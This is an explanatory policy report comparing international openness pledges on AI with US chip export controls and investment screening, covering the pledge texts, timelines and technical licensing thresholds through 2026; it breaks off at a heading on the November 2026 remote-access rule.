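# Pledges of open AI research and export controls on AI chips: can they be reconciled?

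## What is the dispute about?

Chip controls are rules, most of them American, that limit who may buy or rent the computer chips that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. Openness pledges are government statements that AI research and exchange should stay open across borders, or that countries should not use exaggerated national security concerns to restrict technology. The United States introduced its first broad chip controls against China in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since. Meanwhile, many governments have endorsed openness pledges, most of which are not legally binding. Chinese leaders say the controls violate the principle of openness. American officials reply that they restrict sensitive hardware for security reasons and welcome other trade.

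### Why research needs chips as well as ideas

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by passing huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the parameters. Using the finished model to answer users is called inference. Training and inference both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, which run on specialised processors in data centres. People in the field call the computing power these processors supply "compute".

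Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the hardware behind AI, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run for which it gives a figure, Grok 4's, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses as its standard of comparison, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieved a third of that speed in practice, a hundred thousand of them would need nearly six months to complete the run. Poleg estimates that the largest run to date drew over a hundred megawatts of electricity (*Frontier training power draw*) and that the most expensive one cost hundreds of millions of dollars (*The price of the frontier*).

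Yet these runs account for the smaller part of spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only around $500 million went into the final training of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent far less, $141 million and $216 million, according to figures they disclosed when they went public. Final training runs made up 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

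So published ideas are free to read but expensive to test. A laboratory with every paper and no chips can follow the field, but it can test little of what it reads. Openness does save money for companies behind the leaders, because they can learn from others which ideas work and skip many failed experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that account but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

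Inference needs chips as well. OpenAI's computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. A model that its developer gives away still needs hardware to run. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the world's largest open-source model (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). Stored at half a byte each, those parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would just fit in the memory of five Nvidia B300 chips, at 288 gigabytes per chip.

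A developer need not own the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Chinese developers have also rented compute, often from data centres in Southeast Asia. Using chips over a network without taking delivery of them is known in the industry as remote access.

### Who can withhold the chips

No single company makes an advanced AI chip from start to finish. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design chips and sell them to others, while Google and Amazon design theirs largely for their own data centres. Huawei designs China's leading line, the Ascend. The American designers depend on TSMC in Taiwan, which Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's most advanced chip-making capacity. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks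 of memory chips that feed them data fast enough to keep them working. Three companies supply it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single package.

With so few suppliers, a shortage anywhere in the chain can decide who gets compute, even before a government steps in. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Governments can restrict supply further. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of this memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New American controls, which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs dates to 2 December with a later deadline for some items, then all but closed the Chinese market. Samsung is a South Korean company,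 but American law claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology, so Washington can block a sale between two foreign companies.

China relies on Huawei and SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, to make its own AI chips. The controls prevent SMIC from obtaining the most advanced chip-printing machines, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

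Ownership is just as lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, so it understates how much compute Chinese developers can use.

### Licences, screening and declarations

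The University of Arkansas at Little Rock's glossary defines an export control as a law, policy or regulation that governs the export of sensitive items. Often a control requires the seller to apply for a licence, which is official approval for a particular export, rather than banning the export. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides whether to license exports of AI chips. *Part 750* of its regulations, on applications, covers granting, refusing, suspending and revoking licences.

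Much therefore depends on how officials judge an application. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. BIS can thus turn a near-ban into a negotiable permit, and could turn it back again, without changing which goods need a licence.

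Investment screening lets governments restrict cross-border investment, much as export controls let them restrict trade in goods. A government reviews a foreign investor's planned stake in a domestic company (inbound screening) or its own investors' plans abroad (outbound screening), and may forbid the deal or attach conditions.

Governments use non-binding declarations to state a shared aim without taking on a legal duty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, by contrast, the parties to a treaty must perform it in good faith, and a state that fails to do so commits a legal wrong for which the others can seek redress. A government that ignores an openness pledge made in a declaration may lose credibility, and rivals may quote its words back at it, but it breaks no law and no court will order it to comply. Chip controls are binding domestic law, and an exporter who defies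 them risks prosecution.

### Two events of 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with his first keynote there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*). He urged governments to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*, the English version from the state news agency Xinhua). He also asked them to respect the diversity of civilisations and to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, with an important role for the United Nations.

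After calling for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and to oppose putting one country's security above that of others. Although it came in a passage about safety, this is the sentence that matters most for chips.

Xi's complaint about "overstretching" is one of degree, since he accepted that AI brings security risks and that states should legislate against them. He gave no test for telling a reasonable security measure from an overstretched one, and the sentence containing the complaint names no country or policy. Among reporters, Ng and Chan took it as a rebuke to American curbs on technology and described the complaint as longstanding, and Stanciuc also read the speech as criticism of US export controls.

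Xi backed the appeal with offers to developing countries. China would provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, and would set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It would also extend a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries. On the eve of the speech, China had launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai.

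Four months later, on 16 November, BIS made public a rule that extends US export controls to remote access. Earlier controls could stop a chip from being shipped to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chip in Malaysia or Thailand and train a model on it remotely. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman with a bill on the subject, had called this "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026).

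BIS (2026) described the purpose as preventing circumvention "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The same statement said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". American officials thus present themselves as open to exchange but claim a right to make exceptions. The dispute is over how large those exceptions may be and who decides.

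The rule came out on the day President Donald Trump left for Asia to meet Xi (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). It took effect on 19 November (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day of their meeting in Shenzhen. Ng (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug, with the argument over AI chips still unresolved.

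Cooperation and restriction overlap even in the wording of the BIS statement, which seems to announce a restriction on China in vocabulary agreed with China's president. The statement refers throughout to "super intelligence" where earlier documents would have said "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on that term at an earlier summit, where they also agreed to set up a channel on AI safety.

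### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

The first export controls had a stated military aim. BIS (2023) explained that they restricted exports "that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance efforts". According to BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, a second set of rules reinforced them a year later.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China | BIS |
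| 17 October 2023 | BIS reinforces those controls | BIS |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS extends the controls to high-bandwidth memory | Squire Patton Boggs |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced AI chips | Morrison Foerster |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
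| Late 2025 | The United States launches Pax Silica, a framework for AI supply chains among partner countries | Ng and Chan |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS publishes its move to case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China | BIS |
| Mid-May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing, after which the two governments agree to hold a dialogue on AI | Ng and Chan |
| 16 July 2026 | China launches the World AI Cooperation Organization | Stanciuc |
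| 17 July 2026 | Xi asks countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI | Xi |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to set up an AI safety channel | CBS News |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS makes public its rule on remote access, which also rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and leave the chip dispute open | Ng |
| December 2026 | The remote-access rule is in force and open to public comment until 19 January 2027 | Morrison Foerster |

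Can a government keep both an openness pledge and chip controls? The answer depends first on what the pledges actually promise, and to whom.

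## What have governments promised, and who signed?

The United States and China have both accepted several statements in favour of cooperation on AI, but neither has promised the other that it will lift restrictions imposed in the name of security. China alone issued the wording that comes closest to condemning chip controls.

How much a government has promised depends on the wording of its pledge. A government that "encourages" exchange has promised less than one that "opposes" barriers to it, and a promise to share good practice does not commit a government to supplying laboratories with chips.

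### China's proposal of October 2023

The United States tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023. China's foreign ministry put forward principles for governing AI the next day, according to International Business Times. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI. It also opposes creating barriers and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

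Diplomats use the term "unilateral coercive measures" for sanctions that a state imposes without UN Security Council authority. China names no country here, but the description fits the chip controls well, since the United States imposes them under its own law and they cut off supplies.

On research, the ministry asks countries to share knowledge about AI and to release the technology "under open-source terms", meaning that anyone may use and adapt it. It adds that all countries "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". On security, China wants governments to prevent terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, and to keep the technology under human control. But the initiative does not explain what a government may withhold from others in pursuit of those aims. Xi's speech of July 2026 did not explain this either.

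No other government had to accept any of this. The ministry introduces its principles as things "we would like to suggest". The United Nations circulated them to its members as an official document, but that does not imply approval.

### The two UN resolutions of 2024

China and the United States came much closer to a common text in the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat. Each sponsored a resolution on AI in 2024 and supported the other's. Both resolutions are non-binding, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, which means that no state objected strongly enough to force a vote, though some may have disliked individual clauses.

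Washington's resolution, 78/265, came first, on 21 March 2024. China was not an original sponsor but had become a co-sponsor by the time of adoption. *U.S. wins China's support on AI human rights vote* (Axios, 2024) reports that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had worked since December to win China over, and that American diplomats took in comments from 120 countries. UN News (2024) counted more than 120 co-sponsors besides the United States.

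The US-led draft of the UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) mostly concerns safeguards, human rights and help for developing countries, but two passages bear on openness. One says governments should support rules that allow "the dissemination of knowledge and technologies on mutually agreed terms". The other says they should help developing countries to "harness data and compute resources", which implies that poorer countries ought to be able to use compute.

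"Mutually agreed terms" means that nobody has to hand over technology, but it is less clear whose agreement counts. If the American government stops Nvidia from selling a chip to a willing Chinese university, the buyer and seller have agreed but the government has not. Because the Assembly addresses its resolutions mainly to governments, the more natural reading is that a government may also withhold its agreement.

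China's resolution, 78/311, followed on 1 July 2024 with over 140 sponsors. It deals with capacity-building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), encourages member states to increase "international research cooperation" and to set up voluntary joint laboratories, with developing countries' needs in mind (paragraph 5). It also calls for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the life cycle of AI systems (paragraph 6).

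Paragraph 6 is the most pointed sentence about trade in either resolution. The preamble's list of life cycle stages includes development, sale and procurement. A licensing rule that lets a company in Tokyo buy a chip but may refuse the same chip to a company in Shenzhen is hard to call non-discriminatory. An American official could reply that the paragraph covers AI systems, and that the Assembly's list includes neither chips nor data centres.

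The official could also point to the preamble, where the Assembly states that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". BIS gives military modernisation as a reason for its controls. But the same chip can run a weather forecast or a weapons simulation, so the exclusion does not settle whether the resolution covers a particular shipment.

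China gave its own reading of the resolution on the day it was adopted. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He told reporters that such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, and that the rule would divide the world's AI standards and regulations. The United States had nevertheless joined the consensus, so its diplomats presumably thought the investment rule was compatible with paragraph 6.

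China had also accepted milder language than it used on its own the previous autumn. The foreign ministry had called for "equal rights" to develop AI, but the Assembly wrote that states "should enjoy equal opportunities", while respecting intellectual property. The ministry had asked countries to release AI under open-source terms, whereas the Assembly noted the benefits of open-source software and open models "as well as the potential risks". The resolution also omits the ministry's attack on unilateral coercive measures. The nearest equivalent is a concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development and global cooperation. A critic citing that sentence against the chip controls would first have to show that the controls break international law.

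### The Global Digital Compact

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, again by consensus. CCIA (2024), a technology industry association, listed the Compact's subjects as data flows, information integrity, digital public infrastructure and AI. Its main practical result on AI was a set of new UN bodies to pool technical knowledge, policy practices and development funds. The Compact does little to settle who may buy chips, because it mostly concerns who discusses AI governance.

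The Compact is an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, more than ten states broke the "silence procedure", under which a draft passes unless a state objects before a deadline. Russia then tried to amend the Pact at the opening of the summit.

American support has since weakened. In an *Explanation of vote* delivered in the Assembly's disarmament committee during its 2025 session, the Trump administration dissociated itself from language on the Pact in several other resolutions. It added that the Pact "does not create or alter existing international legal obligations". That is a fair statement of the law, and the Biden administration had joined the consensus with the same understanding.

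The United States has only partly withdrawn. The Compact led to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part at working level and that a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

### Paris, Rio de Janeiro and New Delhi

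Outside the UN, governments have made most of their AI pledges at summits, where the host drafts a statement and each guest decides whether to sign. France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The signatories of its statement made it a priority to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (HCAMag, *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*), and they also wanted to avoid market concentration.

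"Open" has no particular meaning in that list and could refer to published research, to models that anyone can download or to markets that foreign companies can enter. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI, which gives a government with military concerns another way to avoid its commitments. The statement is also non-binding. When the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) recorded that all member states' delegations supported endorsing it, officials classified the statement as an "NBI", their abbreviation for a non-binding instrument.

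China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, British officials complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could paralyse a promising technology, and objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American companies. Neither government is reported to have refused because the statement threatened its export controls. Press counts of the signatories range from 58 in The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) to 64 in HCAMag, whose count includes the European Union and the African Union Commission.

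Five months later, BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro. The group, named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has since added members but does not include the United States. Cardoso (2025), in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, says the leaders favour open-source AI and global sharing of technology and knowledge. They were more specific about research than the Paris signatories. The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI* quotes their support for every country's right "to develop capacities in AI research, foster technological autonomy and innovation".

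A right to develop research capacity is weaker than it sounds, because the BRICS leaders did not say who must supply the means. "Technological autonomy" is also in tension with openness, since countries seek autonomy to need less from others. In the statement's opening lines, the leaders placed AI governance under "national regulatory frameworks" and respect for sovereignty, and an American official could use those words to defend a national export law.

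The next summit in the series that includes Paris took place in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February 2026. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration. The participants endorsed shared AI research infrastructure and international scientific collaboration. They also took note of an International Network of AI for Science Institutions, meant to connect researchers and pool their capabilities. This declaration offers scientists more than any of the other summit texts, but it is non-binding. The network is voluntary, as are a charter on wider access to AI tools and a platform for sharing applications. CADE names only two endorsers, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so its account does not show whether the United States and China endorsed the declaration.

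### An organisation based in Shanghai

China has meanwhile moved from proposing principles to founding an institution. It issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025. According to Tanner and colleagues, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization there. Xi promoted the idea at that year's summit of APEC, the forum for Asia-Pacific economies. The United States skipped the summit's leaders' meeting.

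On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories, but not the United States. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended.

This pledge differs from the others in legal form because it creates an intergovernmental organisation, and agreements that do so are normally binding treaties. But its aims are broad: members are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to steer AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry repeats a formula from its 2023 initiative, "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", but omits the earlier objection to exclusive groups and coercive measures. In its description of the agreement, the ministry mentions no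 duty to sell chips, admit foreign researchers or lift restrictions.

### What the APEC leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The most recent text that both the United States and China accepted dates from 19 November 2026, the day the American rule on remote access took effect. All 21 APEC economies adopted it, according to Thailand Business News' *APEC leaders adopt Shenzhen Outlook to accelerate digital trade* (2026). China was the host and had chosen "Openness, Innovation, Cooperation" as its priorities for the year. It therefore had a good opportunity to get American agreement to a clause against security-based restrictions, if such agreement was possible at all.

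In the English text (APEC, 2026), APEC's leaders support "science, technology, and innovation cooperation" and encourage the voluntary exchange of good practice. They commend an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030. They want better protection and enforcement of intellectual property, and they recognise the importance of respecting it when developing new technologies. Protecting intellectual property limits openness, because a company that owns a design may refuse to share it. The leaders describe APEC's way of working as "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building".

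The English paragraphs on trade, supply chains and innovation, where a clause against such restrictions would belong, do not contain one. Neither do the later paragraphs of the Chinese version, 川观新闻's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), which cover jobs, public finance, energy, food, forests, small business and corruption.

The nearest thing to one is in paragraph 9. The leaders hope to keep trade corridors open, chiefly for energy and essential goods, and to address "chokepoints" in supply chains. They also recognise the importance of "transparency of measures that may affect trade or disrupt supply chains". A government can provide that transparency by publishing its restrictions. BIS publishes its rules and invites comment, so the United States could comply without lifting any controls.

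The two language versions differ slightly here. In the English text, the measures themselves may disrupt supply chains, whereas in the Chinese the leaders call policy transparency vital and warn that trade or supply chains may suffer without it. Elsewhere in the Chinese version, the leaders urge economies to deal with malicious misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", where the English has only "digital and emerging technologies". A government could therefore cite this text to justify a security measure, even though nothing in it authorizes blocking exports.

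### Openness among trusted partners

The United States has made its own openness pledges to a chosen group. In the *Pax Silica Declaration* of December 2025, the signatories agree to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which runs from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to models and applications. This pledge goes further on access to hardware than anything in the Shenzhen text.

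The declaration pairs access with protection. Its signatories recognise the importance of working together to enforce their policies for keeping sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". They also intend to strengthen "investment security", which here covers screening investments. A country that signs has therefore accepted the principle behind the chip controls, though not any particular American rule. The declaration does not define a trusted partner or set out a procedure for becoming one.

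Tanner and colleagues call the declaration non-binding. They count 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026, when ten partners joined, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union. Kazakhstan also joined, three weeks before it signed the agreement on China's organisation. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately.

At the same summit the United States and 34 other countries issued the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They intend to "expand access to AI compute" and to advance trusted models, "including both open and closed-source models". They also plan joint research and development, but the projects they list concern energy, minerals, skilled workers and chip supply chains. The statement offers less than the New Delhi declaration to researchers who hope to exchange AI results more freely. Its wording is cautious throughout. The governments "plan", "seek",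 "endeavor" and "intend", and will "explore" exporting AI technology together.

China is not part of either arrangement. Both look much like exclusive groups by the standard of China's 2023 initiative. Washington would answer that a partnership may choose its members, and that 35 governments is a large group.

### The texts side by side

The last two columns show whether each power accepted a text, not whether it has kept to it.

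| Text | Main wording or promise | Subject | Binding? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" | Research, trade, security | No | No | Author |
| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Technology "on mutually agreed terms" | Safeguards, development | No | Lead sponsor | Co-sponsor |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | "Non-discriminatory business environment" | Research, trade, development | No | Joined consensus | Lead sponsor |
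| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | New UN bodies on AI | Governance | No | Joined consensus, later distanced itself | Joined consensus |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent" | Governance, markets | No | Refused | Signed |
| BRICS leaders' statement, July 2025 | Right to develop "capacities in AI research" | Research, development | No | Not a member | Member |
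| Shanghai action plan, July 2025 | Chinese plan for global AI governance | Governance | No | No | Author |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Shared research infrastructure | Research, access | No | Not named by CADE | Not named by CADE |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement, July 2026 | AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" | Governance | Normally, for members | Not among named signatories | Signed |
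| APEC Shenzhen Outlook, November 2026 | "Science, technology, and innovation cooperation" | Trade, innovation | No | Accepted | Accepted, as host |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Access for "trusted partners" | Trade, security | No | Leader | Outside |
| AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | "Expand access to AI compute" | Investment, supply chains | No | Signed | Outside |

Critics of the chip controls often warn that they will fragment research, but none of the five texts contains a promise not to do so. Two of them mention fragmentation of other things. The sponsors of resolution 78/265 wanted to "prevent the fragmentation of the governance" of AI, meaning a patchwork of incompatible rules. The Paris signatories, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*, hoped to "decrease fragmentation" between public and private projects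 that use AI in the public interest. China's 2023 initiative, resolution 78/311 and the Shenzhen text do not contain the word. Critics who accuse Washington of fragmenting research therefore have to rely on softer clauses that encourage research cooperation.

Roughly speaking, strong wording appears only in texts the United States did not sign, and everything it accepted together with China is vague. But the strong wording is mainly in one document, China's 2023 initiative, which China did not have to negotiate with any other state. Other texts the United States did not sign are not strongly worded. The Paris statement is about as vague as the texts the United States accepted, and the treaty behind China's own organisation, as Beijing describes it, is no sharper.

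Resolution 78/311 is weakened more by its limits than by its wording. It is only a recommendation, it excludes military AI, and its research clause concerns help for developing countries. Calling it vague is a little unfair, because it includes the demanding word "non-discriminatory," which American diplomats did not block.

American objections probably explain some of the soft wording. APEC works by consensus, so the United States could have blocked any sentence it disliked. But the final text does not show who removed what, or whether China ever proposed a clause against security-based restrictions. China may also prefer loose language, partly because a precise rule against such restrictions would bind Beijing too. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) examined what China said about AI at the United Nations in 2024 and 2025 and found "deliberate use of normative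 ambiguity". It argues that broad principles limit outside scrutiny and leave room for policy to vary at home.

The United States may be growing less committed even to the promises it accepted. Both resolutions of 2024 present AI as a means of reaching the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. In its statement to the disarmament committee in 2025, the United States rejected "all references" to those goals and called the programme behind them inconsistent with American sovereignty. It did not withdraw its support for the AI resolutions, and General Assembly resolutions have no withdrawal procedure. But the present administration would probably not accept either text again as it stands. The Shenzhen Outlook, which the administration did accept, has no equivalent of paragraph 6.

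## What do chip controls and investment screening forbid, and what do they leave open?

The chip controls are much more exact than the pledges. BIS scores advanced chips by their arithmetic speed and lists the countries where a buyer needs a licence for them. Since November 2026 it has also limited how much computing power a data centre abroad may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Investment screening is less exact because officials judge many deals individually. Neither system stops scientists from publishing papers or companies from giving away models.

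### The rule of October 2022

The United States has tried since 2018 to limit both China's ability to make advanced chips and its access to the computing that depends on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. At first it mostly targeted individual companies through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain goods without a licence. BIS added Huawei to the list in 2019.

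The October 2022 rule blocked designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips anywhere in China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". According to Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls*, exporters also needed a licence for goods going to Chinese supercomputers or to semiconductor development and production in China. BIS also claimed authority over more chips made outside the United States.

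A chip needed a licence under this rule only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure of arithmetic performance that BIS now calls total processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and reached exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia therefore made a version for China, the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but was legal to sell because its connection ran at 400 gigabytes a second.

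CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticizes BIS for relying too heavily on connection speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. It adds that BIS underestimated how far a developer could get by using many weaker chips, which is wasteful but works.

### October 2023 and the measure of a chip

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains that the new rule dropped connection speed as a test. Slowing a chip's connections no longer helped manufacturers avoid the controls, because BIS now looked mainly at the chip's arithmetic speed.

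Total processing performance, or TPP, is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An AI chip can usually perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a count of operations alone would depend on which format the manufacturer advertised. Multiplying by the bit length removes most of that difference. BIS counts a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a model, as two operations, as manufacturers do in their data sheets.

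Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists a speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. According to a footnote, this is the speed with sparsity, a technique that doubles the chip's nominal speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. BIS uses the speed without sparsity, 989.5 trillion, so the H100's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800, half of what the listed speed would give.

The same calculation applies to the B200, from Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia lists 72,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, again with sparsity, for a system of eight B200s. Each chip therefore performs 4,500 trillion without sparsity, and its TPP is 4,500 × 8, or 36,000.

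Under the 2023 rule, a data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. A weaker chip may also need one if it has a high performance density, which BIS calculates by dividing TPP by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon and a density of 19, more than three times the 5.92 at which the strictest limit begins. Without this test, a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and sell them together. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just under the new limits.

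The 2023 rule also covered more buyers. BIS extended the licence requirement to all of Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under an American arms embargo, and to two further groups, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the number of D:5 countries at more than 20, including China, Iran and North Korea. Exporters also needed a licence, wherever the chips were going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the rule by taking delivery in Singapore.

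US controls on chip exports to China still depend on TPP. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its licensing policy in January 2026, it offered case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's B200 does not.

### The worldwide licensing rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to manage the distribution of AI chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export them to any country, but exempted some buyers. Eighteen close partners could import chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. Most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, would each have had a ceiling on licensed imports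 of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the three years to 2027.

Those ceilings would seldom have constrained universities and small companies. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), an exception let each buyer purchase up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, enough for about 1,700 H100s.

The rule also covered the weights of AI models, the trained parameters described earlier, which can be copied and sent over a network. BIS had never before put model weights on its list of controlled items. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers kept the weights private. BIS left out open-weight models, which anyone can download.

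Exporters generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained on the books for another eighteen months, leaving companies unsure which of its provisions still applied.

A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), remained in force. It applies to factories that make and package chips for other companies. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have good evidence otherwise, such as BIS approval of the chip's designer. Without this presumption, a Chinese company could send its own design to a factory abroad under a harmless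 description and receive an AI chip that no American company had sold.

### The rule of November 2026

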